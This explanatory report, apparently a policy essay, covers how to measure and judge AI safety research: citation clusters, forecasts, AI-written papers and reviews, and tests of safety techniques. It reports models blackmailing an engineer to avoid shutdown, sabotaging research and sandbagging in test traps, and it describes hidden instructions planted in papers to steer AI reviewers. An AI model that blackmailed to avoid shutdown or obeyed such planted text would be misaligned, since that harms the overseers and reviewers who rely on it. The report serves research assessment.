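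The total of 29,858 includes every article in the qualifying clusters, but a cluster could qualify even if only a quarter of its articles contained any of the terms. The threshold therefore guarantees only about 7,500 matching articles. Many of the others may be relevant but use different words, and finding those is the main reason to use clusters. Some will be irrelevant, and the total leaves out relevant articles elsewhere on the map. ETO's similar total for AI safety articles uses a different definition, so it doesn't confirm this one.

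### Forecasting which clusters will grow

Funders would also like to know where research is heading. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, developed the method that CSET first used. They tried to predict which clusters would increase their share of all scientific papers by more than 8% a year over the next three years, and gave each cluster a score:

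score = (0.473 × youth of its papers) + (0.292 × closeness to its peak year) + (0.113 × papers in top journals) + (0.100 × shift towards citing recent work)

All four measures are on a common scale. A cluster scores highest if its papers are recent and its share of publications is at its highest point so far.

Klavans and colleagues judged the forecasts as meteorologists judge storm warnings, with the critical success index (CSI):

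CSI = correct warnings ÷ (correct warnings + false alarms + missed events)

Suppose 100 storms occur and forecasters issue 150 warnings, of which 50 are right. They raised 100 false alarms and missed 50 storms, so the index is 50 ÷ (50 + 100 + 50), or 25%. Klavans and colleagues describe this as roughly the state of the art for forecasting storms three days ahead, and they used it as their pass mark.

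In computing, the forecasts from 2014 passed comfortably. Of the flagged clusters, 42.9% grew as predicted, and these made up 64.5% of all the clusters that grew that fast. Together, the two rates give an index of about 35%. Only about 5% of computing clusters grew so quickly, so the method did far better than guessing. Eight of its ten highest-ranked clusters grew as predicted, including one on the internet of things.

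The method worked less well on CSET's data, which combined four databases with patchier citation links. When Rahkovsky and colleagues tested it on past years, it scored 17% overall and 19% for AI clusters. The AI score ranged from 8% to 43% across runs, mainly because the algorithm's randomness changed which AI clusters there were to forecast. The researchers still predicted that 161 of 600 AI clusters would grow exceptionally fast between May 2020 and May 2023, including clusters on interpretability and on bias and fairness.

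The forecasts did even worse in use. Only about 10% of the clusters that the model flagged went on to grow that fast, according to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*. The earlier test score of 17% would mean that about 29% of flagged clusters grew that fast, if false alarms and misses were equally common. In ETO's newer training data, under 9% of clusters were fast-growing. If the true share was close to 9%, the old forecasts were hardly better than picking clusters at random.

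This also undermines Rahkovsky and colleagues' comparison of funders. Of the AI clusters that the US National Science Foundation supported most heavily, 35% were on the list for exceptional growth, compared with 22% for the European Commission. With so many false alarms, those percentages are weak evidence of which funder was better at backing growing areas.

ETO has since replaced the model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster. ETO reports large gains in predictive power, but users can no longer see which factors produced a forecast. ETO tested the network on clusters held back from training, but these came from the same years as the training clusters, 2015 to 2022. Predicting years outside the training data is harder. The forecasts from July 2026 cover 2026 to 2028, so nobody can score them fully until 2029.

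Even a perfect forecast would predict only growth in papers. It could also contribute to that growth if funders supported the clusters it identified.

### What does a high citation count mean?

According to ETO, safety articles from 2018 to 2023 have an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Safety research may be better than other AI research, more fashionable, or concentrated in fields where all papers are cited more.

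Papers in a fast-growing field gather citations easily because many newer papers can cite them. This growth effect probably doesn't explain much here, because AI research as a whole grew about as fast as safety research.

The mix of subjects is a more likely explanation. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compared 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences and found clear differences even between branches of AI, with computer vision having the most academic impact. Many of the best-known studies of adversarial examples use images, so safety research may owe part of its lead to computer vision. It would be fairer to compare each safety article with others from the same field and year. ETO already ranks the main articles in each cluster this way, but it does not adjust its averages of 28 and 16 for field or year.

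A few very popular papers also pull the average up. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which averaged 48 citations each. Of these, 1,643 were among the most cited tenth worldwide and averaged 235. These 14% of the American articles received 68% of the citations. The rest averaged about 18, not far above the average of 16 for AI as a whole, though the AI-wide average includes that field's popular papers.

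The average is not very stable either. For 2017 to 2022, ETO reported an average of 33 citations for safety and the same 16 for AI. Moving the window forward by a year cut safety's lead from 17 citations to 12.

Citations also don't show that a technique works. The two most cited papers in Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters are early studies of adversarial examples, and one of them had more than 6,000 citations. Thousands of researchers evidently thought the problem was worth mentioning, but a policymaker can't learn from their citations whether anyone has solved it. So the gap between 28 and 16 is decent evidence that some safety papers attract a lot of attention, but very weak evidence that safety research is better.

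### Who works with whom

Citations can link two papers whose authors have never spoken. To see who works together, Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across the safety and ethics papers they had collected. They preferred this to citations because writing a paper together is direct evidence of collaboration, while people cite papers for many reasons.

One study of collaboration in AI safety and ethics left out authors with only one paper in its collection, which reduced the network from 20,690 people to 4,564. It then labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers. Its main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community, which it presents as evidence of a deep divide.

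The divide looks less deep when mixed authors are included. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations are with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations are with other ethics authors. For every 100 collaborations between two safety authors, there must then be about 36 between a safety author and an ethics author, and about 77 between two ethics authors. So 177 of these 213 collaborations, or exactly 83.1%, are within one community, which leaves no room for collaborations with mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network.

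The figure therefore covers only specialists. Safety specialists and ethics specialists seldom write together. About 17% of the collaborations among them are between the two groups, compared with about half if they paired at random. But half the people in the network have published work that touches on both subjects. A single keyword from the other list is enough to classify an author as mixed, so the divide is probably smaller than the 17% suggests but larger than the share of mixed authors suggests.

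The links between the two communities also depend on a small number of people. 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations that were between the communities fell from 17% to 10%. A funder who wants the communities to cooperate should probably know who these authors are, because a few career changes could undo much of the contact.

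### Nine papers on control

The tracker of three machine-learning conferences sorted the 2,328 safety papers it found from 2019 to 2026 into 17 topics, with one topic per paper. Some topics have a great many papers and others have almost none.

| Topic | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what goes on inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
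| Adversarial robustness | Making models withstand altered inputs | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people can't easily check | 164 |
| Monitoring | Watching models for signs of bad behaviour | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | Studying whether models mislead people | 34 |
| Control | Getting safe work from a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers | 9 |
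| Model organisms | Building models that misbehave on purpose, in order to study them | 5 |

An official could reasonably read low paper counts as gaps in research. Interpretability has 73 times as many papers as control, so a government that fears losing control of advanced AI might fund control research first. But the low count could also mean that researchers publish control research elsewhere.

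Part of the gap probably comes from the labels. Each paper could have only one topic, but a study of how to catch a model sabotaging its work could count as control, monitoring, or scheming and deception. The three topics total 96 papers, which is still small but more than ten times the number for control alone.

The tracker's data on affiliations support the idea that conferences show only part of the work. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a safety organisation or funder on the tracker's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available were linked, or 16%. Researchers outside these organisations produced most of the growth, so the conference totals mainly reflect what interests the wider research community and are a weaker guide to what specialist organisations are doing. The 16% is a minimum, because the tracker checked a fixed list of names and missed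 an estimated 10% of affiliations.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives a better view of the specialists. The review covers a year of alignment preprints, posts on a specialist forum and Twitter discussion, and sorts about 800 links by research topic. Control has its own entry, which lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and the research organisation Redwood among those working on it. With that many organisations involved, a count of nine conference papers in eight years is clearly a poor measure of the topic.

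Some of the work in the review would be hard to find in any citation database. One example is an AISI update on its investigations into sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Another is a Google DeepMind progress report on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts people can understand. The team reported negative results and said it was giving this research lower priority. Interpretability is the largest topic at the conferences, so a funder deciding whether to support more of it would want to know that a leading team had lost confidence in one of the field's tools.

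Publication elsewhere better explains why control looks small, although the same evidence suggests that the wider research community has not yet taken up the topic. Other topics look small by any measure. Arb Research estimates that between one and ten people work full-time on testing whether models can hide messages in ordinary text, compared with more than 100 on red-teaming. Whether a small topic is neglected depends on how much it matters, which is a question for the experts who rank research priorities.

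The review also has limitations. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the topics. Arb Research left out misuse and policy, used only public information, and admits that it mostly captured work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about. The earliest ideas may be missing from both the conferences and the review.

### What companies could add

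AI companies hold much of the remaining evidence. Much of the safety work that OpenAI makes public now appears in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Arb Research says these run to about 60 pages. An official who followed only journals and conferences would miss most of this work. The review also lists an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment, and both companies published the findings themselves.

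Company reports can cover things that outside researchers can't study, such as tests on models before release. They can also show whether a technique is used in a product, which citation maps can't. But each company decides what to test and what to publish, so a long system card doesn't necessarily mean a safe model. Differences between companies' reports may only reflect how much each one discloses.

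Information about models already in use is especially valuable. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes research on models before release from research on how they behave in the market. Outsiders can do some of the first kind by testing models that anyone can download. For the second, they usually need the company's records of how people use its product and what goes wrong.

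Governments could get a clearer picture by asking every large developer the same few questions each year. They could ask how many people work on each safety topic. Arb Research estimates that safety staff make up under 5% of the workforce at each of five large companies, but the companies could easily replace this outside estimate with a real figure. Governments could also ask which techniques developers have tried and dropped, since companies have little reason to advertise failures and other researchers may be wasting money on the same ideas. Some answers, such as a working method for getting past a safeguard, would be dangerous to publish, so companies could give those to a body like AISI in confidence.

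## What happens to monitoring when AI writes and reviews the papers?

The number of papers on a topic is a reasonable guide to the amount of research only if a paper takes effort to write. AI has made papers much easier to write, and it now does part of the reviewing too.

Of the seven fields compared in *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025), information and computer sciences grew fastest. Publications in the field rose 72% between 2019 and 2024, from 475,933 to 818,642, while economics came second with 34%. Nearly half of the increase in computing had come by 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, so AI writing can't explain all of it.

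Growth since then has been much faster on arXiv, a server where researchers post preprints. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The previous doubling had taken eight years. Submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years (Avasthi, 2026).

### Two papers a month

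On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris explains that people could once write papers only so fast, so moderators had to restrain only a few of them. With AI, that practical limit may no longer apply. arXiv calls the new rule a stopgap while it improves its procedures.

Authors may use AI in their research if they disclose it. But Gault (2026) reports that arXiv is receiving a growing number of thin papers, "salami" papers that spread one study over several articles, and dense AI-written papers. A small share of authors takes up a disproportionate amount of the volunteer screeners' time.

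In October submissions rose another 4% to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the limit, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. But the total could easily keep rising. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) notes. Five people who write together can still submit 120 papers a year. The limit also doesn't slow the arrival of new authors.

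Such rules change what monitors can count. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer-science review articles and position papers (papers that argue for a view) unless they had already passed peer review. Preprint counts could show fewer of these papers after that date even if researchers wrote just as many. Avasthi objects that the new limit ties the amount of science on record to moderators' time rather than to how much science people do. That objection matters to anyone who uses preprint totals to measure research.

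### What cheap writing does to each signal

AI writing distorts paper counts more directly than it distorts other measures. If ten teams each use AI to split one study into three papers, the count triples but the amount of research stays the same. Each field's share of papers would stay the same if every field did this equally, but some researchers use AI to write far more than others. If safety researchers adopted AI writing faster than the rest of AI, safety's share of papers would grow without any extra safety research.

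Acceptance at a conference is a stronger signal because somebody has assessed the paper. It still gets weaker as poor submissions multiply, because reviewers accept some of them by mistake. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 good papers and 4,000 weak ones, and its reviewers accept 60% of the good papers and 10% of the weak ones. It accepts 600 good papers and 400 weak ones, so 60% of the accepted papers are good. If the number of weak submissions triples and the reviewers accept the same percentages, it accepts 600 good papers and 1,200 weak ones, so only a third of the accepted papers are good.

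As submissions increase, reviewers may not be able to review each paper as carefully. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each (ICLR, 2026). In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) puts submissions for the 2027 conference at 60,000. With the same number of reviewers and reviews per submission, each reviewer would have to write about 13. ICLR can recruit more reviewers, but they will probably be less experienced on average.

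AI also makes citations easier to produce. A hundred extra papers with 30 references each add 3,000 citations and make the topics they cite look more influential. Some AI-written references point to works that don't exist, a problem ICLR mentions in its rules on language models. It is unclear how much of the recent growth in citations comes from AI-written papers.

Some papers contain results that nobody has measured. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists more than 30 ICLR submissions and preprints with blanks where results should be, or with warnings that results are placeholders. One preprint's abstract reports a 100% success rate on a set of proofs, but the caption of the table behind it reads "Planning scenario, not measured results". Shah cautions that the examples don't establish that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive.

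Shah found a few dozen papers, a tiny fraction of the total, but could detect only those whose authors had left the evidence in. The classifiers behind the main counts of safety research use titles and abstracts, so they would count a paper with invented results like any other.

### How common are AI-written papers and reviews?

Many of the published rates come from Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software. Its detector splits a document into passages of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a passage if the probability is above 75%. A paper's score is the percentage of passages flagged.

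NeurIPS (2026) used the detector to enforce a rule that people must substantially write their own position papers. It compared the results with those for its datasets and evaluations track and for FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability.

| Papers | Number | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
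| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets and evaluations, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets and evaluations, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 (before ChatGPT) | 159 | None | None | None |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | None |

The FAccT rows cover only accepted papers, so they probably understate AI writing among submissions. NeurIPS rejected 178 position papers without review and asked for evidence that another 123 complied with the rule.

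A score of 100% doesn't mean that AI wrote every word, because a long passage may contain only some AI text. When NeurIPS cut the passages to about 100 words, the share of 2026 position papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. But shorter passages also made the detector miss more AI text. Ten papers generated by ChatGPT all scored 100% with the standard passages, but only seven scored at least 90% with the shorter ones. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise from 2025 to 2026 than for the level in either year.

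Rates were lower at ICLR 2026, where Pangram found that 9% of submissions were more than half AI text. According to figures Downes quotes, it classed 199 papers, or 1%, as fully AI-generated. Pangram classed a much larger share of the reviews, 21%, as fully AI-generated.

The detector seldom mistakes purely human writing for AI. None of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022 scored 50% or higher. That result alone can't rule out an error rate of up to about 2%, but NeurIPS cites audits that put the rate below 0.1%. Errors are more common when AI polishes text that a person wrote. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged about 3% of such reviews. Even if most ICLR reviews were polished this way, that error would explain only 2 or 3 of the 21 percentage points.

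A second detector gave a very different result. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared the two detectors on the reviews of about 600 ICLR papers, but nobody knows which of those reviews AI wrote.

| Class of review | Pangram's detector | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Refined with AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

Both detectors found signs of AI in more than half the reviews, but they gave different estimates of how much of the writing AI did. The difference matters because a reviewer who used AI to tidy up the wording may still have read the paper.

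Complaints from authors provide some evidence that Pangram can detect AI-generated reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) identified 58 cases in which ICLR authors accused a reviewer of using AI, and Pangram had flagged 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated. But authors probably complain about the most obvious cases, so the complaints don't show how accurate Pangram is on borderline ones.

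ICML tried a different method of detection, hiding instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers that a language model could read but people couldn't see. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers linked to them had broken the rules on AI. The method could detect only reviewers who gave the file to a model.

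Many more reviewers admitted to using AI when ICML asked them anonymously. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of respondents under a complete ban said they had used a language model. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered, so the true rate could be quite different.

ICML also randomly assigned some reviewers to the ban and others to a rule that allowed limited use of AI. The choice of rule had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But because so many reviewers ignored the ban, the experiment tests the effect of the rules better than the effect of using AI to review.

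Fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 gave papers an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Papers with more AI text received lower scores, so the acceptance process probably still filters out some of the weaker ones. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that AI reviews also tend to resemble each other, so three favourable AI reviews are weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

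### Which claims can a machine check?

Papers that are easy to produce with AI do less harm when their results are also easy to check. The Xena Project reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the mathematics papers OpenAI released the month before came with proof code that a computer can check. A program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Readers still have to confirm that the code states the theorem they care about, but they don't need to know whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

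A benchmark result takes more work to check because another team has to rerun the experiment, which requires computing power and usually the original code. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found that a growing number of NeurIPS papers mention GitHub, a site for sharing code, but many still don't. They also warn that sharing code doesn't guarantee that a finding will hold up under a different method. When researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, only 36% of the findings held up.

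Most safety claims can't be checked by software the way a mathematical proof can. If a developer says its model won't help anyone grow a pathogen, the claim covers every possible request, and testers can try only some of them. AI can make the paper behind a weak claim as polished as the paper behind a strong one, so good writing no longer helps officials tell them apart.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue that when a literature is full of unreliable findings, companies gain more influence over regulators because they have better information. They want researchers to register their predictions before running an experiment and to publish negative results. Both practices would give officials something to judge besides how well a paper is written.

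### Can AI help monitors read?

Analysts who track research can use language models too. Models already sort papers by topic, and analysts can estimate the error rate by checking a sample. Models can also summarise long papers and flag pairs that seem to report the same experiment. A person could then check the pairs and count each study once, which would correct some of the overcounting caused by salami papers, which split one study across several publications.

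Models are probably most useful for drawing up a shortlist. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found 58 complaints about AI reviews in 159,775 comments by authors. A keyword filter narrowed down the comments, a language model classified those that remained, and researchers checked each candidate by hand. The hand check removes false alarms, but it can't recover complaints that the filter or the model missed.

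There is also some evidence that AI can find specific faults in a paper. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors private feedback on their drafts. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of authors who used it at ICML. Among respondents with theoretical results, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Google staff helped write the announcement, which doesn't say how often the tool raised false alarms. But the gaps these respondents reported were probably real, since they had little reason to spend an hour fixing one that wasn't.

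An overall score from a model is harder to trust. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers. This is a strict test, since a model that gave its usual score in 94.5% of runs would get about the same result. But consistency doesn't show that the usual score is right. Human reviewers often disagree over papers and grants, so they aren't a perfect standard either.

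Authors can also try to manipulate the score. ICML's trap relied on models following hidden instructions, and an author could hide a request for a favourable review in the same way. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, warns of this weakness more generally. If a funder let a model choose which papers to read, authors would have a reason to write papers that the model would choose.

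Models did worst at judging a paper's relevance to extreme risks, which matters most to a government worried about catastrophe. The team behind the tracker of three machine-learning conferences used a model to rate how central safety was to each paper. They considered scoring relevance to extreme risks too, but left it out because models judged it poorly. They give no figures, and they note that people's judgements can also be contradictory. Officials can therefore use a model to find papers about loss of control, but they still need experts to judge which of those papers might help prevent it.

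## How can a non-specialist tell whether a safety technique works?

AI can now make a weak paper read as well as a strong one, so officials have to judge a safety technique by how people have tested it. They can do much of this without following the mathematics.

Dosecheck, the imaginary technique that stops a medical chatbot from guessing drug doses, goes through five tests, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest evidence. Its inventors first try it on their own 1,000 questions, and then on questions they did not use while developing it. Later, a university group with no stake in the result rebuilds it. Somebody then tries it on one of the most capable models available. Finally, developers release it to the public and monitor the results.

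| Evidence | What could still be wrong | What an official should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own benchmark | They may have tuned the technique to these questions or compared it with a weak alternative | What does the best simple method score on the same questions, and what got worse? |
| New test cases | The same people chose the new cases, which may closely resemble the old ones | Who wrote the new cases, and how do they differ from the training examples? |
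| An independent team | The team may have repeated a flawed test, or used a small, old model because it could afford nothing else | Did the team design its own test or rerun the original, and who paid for it? |
| A current frontier model | The model may behave better when it recognises a test, and its successor may behave differently | Which version did the testers use, and what access did they have? |
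| Deployed use | Other things change at the same time, and the developer holds the records | What would the records look like if the technique had failed? |

A technique can skip steps. If a developer puts one into a product before anyone outside the company has tested it, its use by millions of people shows only that the developer approves of it. Officials should therefore ask about every step, not just the highest one reached. A technique that fails near the top, on a frontier model, may still suit a simpler system such as a hospital's scheduling software.

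### What kinds of evidence do papers offer?

Most published safety research relies on benchmarks and other automated scores. Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and evidence in 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers from 2020 to 2025. A paper could have more than one kind of method or evidence.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
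| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

In six years, only about 17 safety papers drew on systems in use, and about nine audited one. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because a language model sorted the papers by title and abstract and would have missed evidence that appears only in the body. The count also leaves out company reports, where evidence about products is most likely to appear. Some safety research also concerns systems that can't be audited because they don't exist yet.

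Automated metrics cost little to run, so researchers can test thousands of cases, and other teams can easily repeat the tests. But a precise score may measure the wrong thing.

### When a safety score measures general ability

If a safety benchmark rewards general ability, a developer can score higher on it just by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as presenting capability gains as safety gains, and measures how many popular safety benchmarks make this possible.

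Researchers began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the researchers could compress the 12 results into a single capabilities score for each model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of tests on which the models differ most. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

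Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by their score on each safety benchmark. Spearman's correlation measures how well two such rankings match:

correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 − 6S ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between their capability and safety ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 for safety. Two models' ranks differ by one place, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9, or 90%. Anyone who knew the capability ranking could have come close to guessing the safety ranking. If the safety ranks were 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, S would be 14 and the correlation would be 30%.

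Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and several safety benchmarks exceeded that.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts (a test used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
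| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

A negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse. Overall, around half the benchmarks largely tracked capability.

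The properties these benchmarks test still matter. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, whatever the cause. But the improvement would probably have come anyway as models grew, so it is poor evidence that safety research achieved anything. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would also produce one.

A benchmark that tracks capability across different models can still be informative when researchers test the same model with and without a technique, provided the technique doesn't change the model's general ability. One example is the Brier score, which is calculated by comparing a model's stated confidence with the right answers. Ren and colleagues found that it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, but they accept that it can help compare techniques within one model.

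They doubt that researchers will stick to such careful uses. BBQ, a social bias benchmark, includes unambiguous questions that its makers intended as a point of comparison. Scores on these questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind has reported them as a measure of safety.

The percentages are out of date because the study used models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are several generations old. Ren and colleagues recommended that developers recheck benchmarks as training methods change, and that every new safety benchmark come with its capability correlation. Silva and Oduro later cited their argument as a reason for leaving general gains in reliability out of their count of safety research. Officials can use the same idea without statistics by asking whether a larger model with no extra safety work would have scored just as well.

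### Training to the test

A technique can also do well on a benchmark because its developers trained the model on something very similar to the test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into this problem with alignment training. In 2025 it had reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

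*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train out this behaviour. Its test used three kinds of trap, tempting the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. All the trained versions started from Claude Sonnet 4, so a more capable starting model can't explain the differences between them. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

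| Extra training material | Tokens | Share of traps in which the model misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar traps | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

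The advice conversations look much less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Training on them still matched the best result from training on the imitation traps, with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

The two methods performed differently in a separate automated audit that covered a much wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on imitation traps did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. An official who saw only the two scores of 1% would have thought the methods equally good. Training on the traps may even be harmful, because it removes a warning sign without doing much about the underlying problem.

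Anthropic's products offer some further evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company trained on imitation traps, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

The result also depended on how Claude wrote the advice examples. It drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the model misbehaved in 19% of traps, hardly better than with no extra training. Another team copying the general idea could easily miss this step, and might then report that the method didn't work.

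The technique has passed new test cases, and Anthropic has used it in its main models since Opus 4.5, but no independent team has confirmed the results. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that a related method also greatly reduced this kind of misbehaviour, though they worked with Anthropic and Kutasov was one of their advisers. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies' models may respond differently, and that their audits can't rule out dangerous behaviour in untested situations.

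Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of another Anthropic team, that alignment training often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier result, because one kind of training can generalise better than another and still generalise poorly. Lindsey's assessment is fairly credible because Anthropic has little to gain from it.

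### How sparse autoencoders lost their appeal

Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool that researchers have compared with a simple alternative. A language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite that list as a combination of a few items from a large vocabulary. Researchers hoped each item would match a concept people understand, such as deception, so that they could see which concepts a model was using.

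In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe promising early studies in which sparse autoencoders helped remove bias from a classifier and find undesirable features in a model of people's preferences. But they note that each study examined a single example in detail, and that the comparisons with other methods varied in rigour. They also found surprisingly few published failures.

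In tests described in the blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, sparse autoencoders at first seemed good at finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods then achieved similar results. The researchers say this happened repeatedly, with the gains disappearing once they had looked hard for a strong alternative. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, which makes the negative result more convincing.

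In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the tool on a practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how to weight the numbers inside the model. They trained both on some ways of disguising a harmful request and kept others for the final test.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on requests disguised in new ways. A single item from the sparse autoencoder's vocabulary couldn't properly sort even the training examples. A combination of about 20 items did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but clearly worse on 3,850 examples of unfamiliar kinds. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap with the probe. The autoencoder would have looked much better if the team had tested it only on familiar kinds of request.

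Smith and colleagues made further work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They said that their own result was not enough to justify this, but that other teams had reached similar conclusions on other tasks.

Smith and colleagues themselves make much of the reasonable case for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so it can find patterns nobody thought to look for, which a probe cannot do because it depends on labels. In this project, it revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets. The team removed those differences before comparing the methods, which may have helped the probe. It is also hard to tell a permanent flaw from one that a better design would fix, and a newer version had already reduced some known problems.

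But this defends sparse autoencoders as a more modest tool than many researchers had hoped for, one that suggests ideas for other methods to check rather than making models readable. That is still useful, but it justifies a smaller investment.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 ICML conference paper, used artificial data in which the researchers knew the correct features. Three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. A high score for reconstructing the data was therefore weak evidence that the tool had found the right features.

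*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team has since shifted more broadly, away from fully reverse-engineering models and towards solving specific safety problems. Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic but attributes it mainly to the urgent needs of current safety work, so that shift isn't a second judgement of sparse autoencoders.

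### Would another team get the same result?

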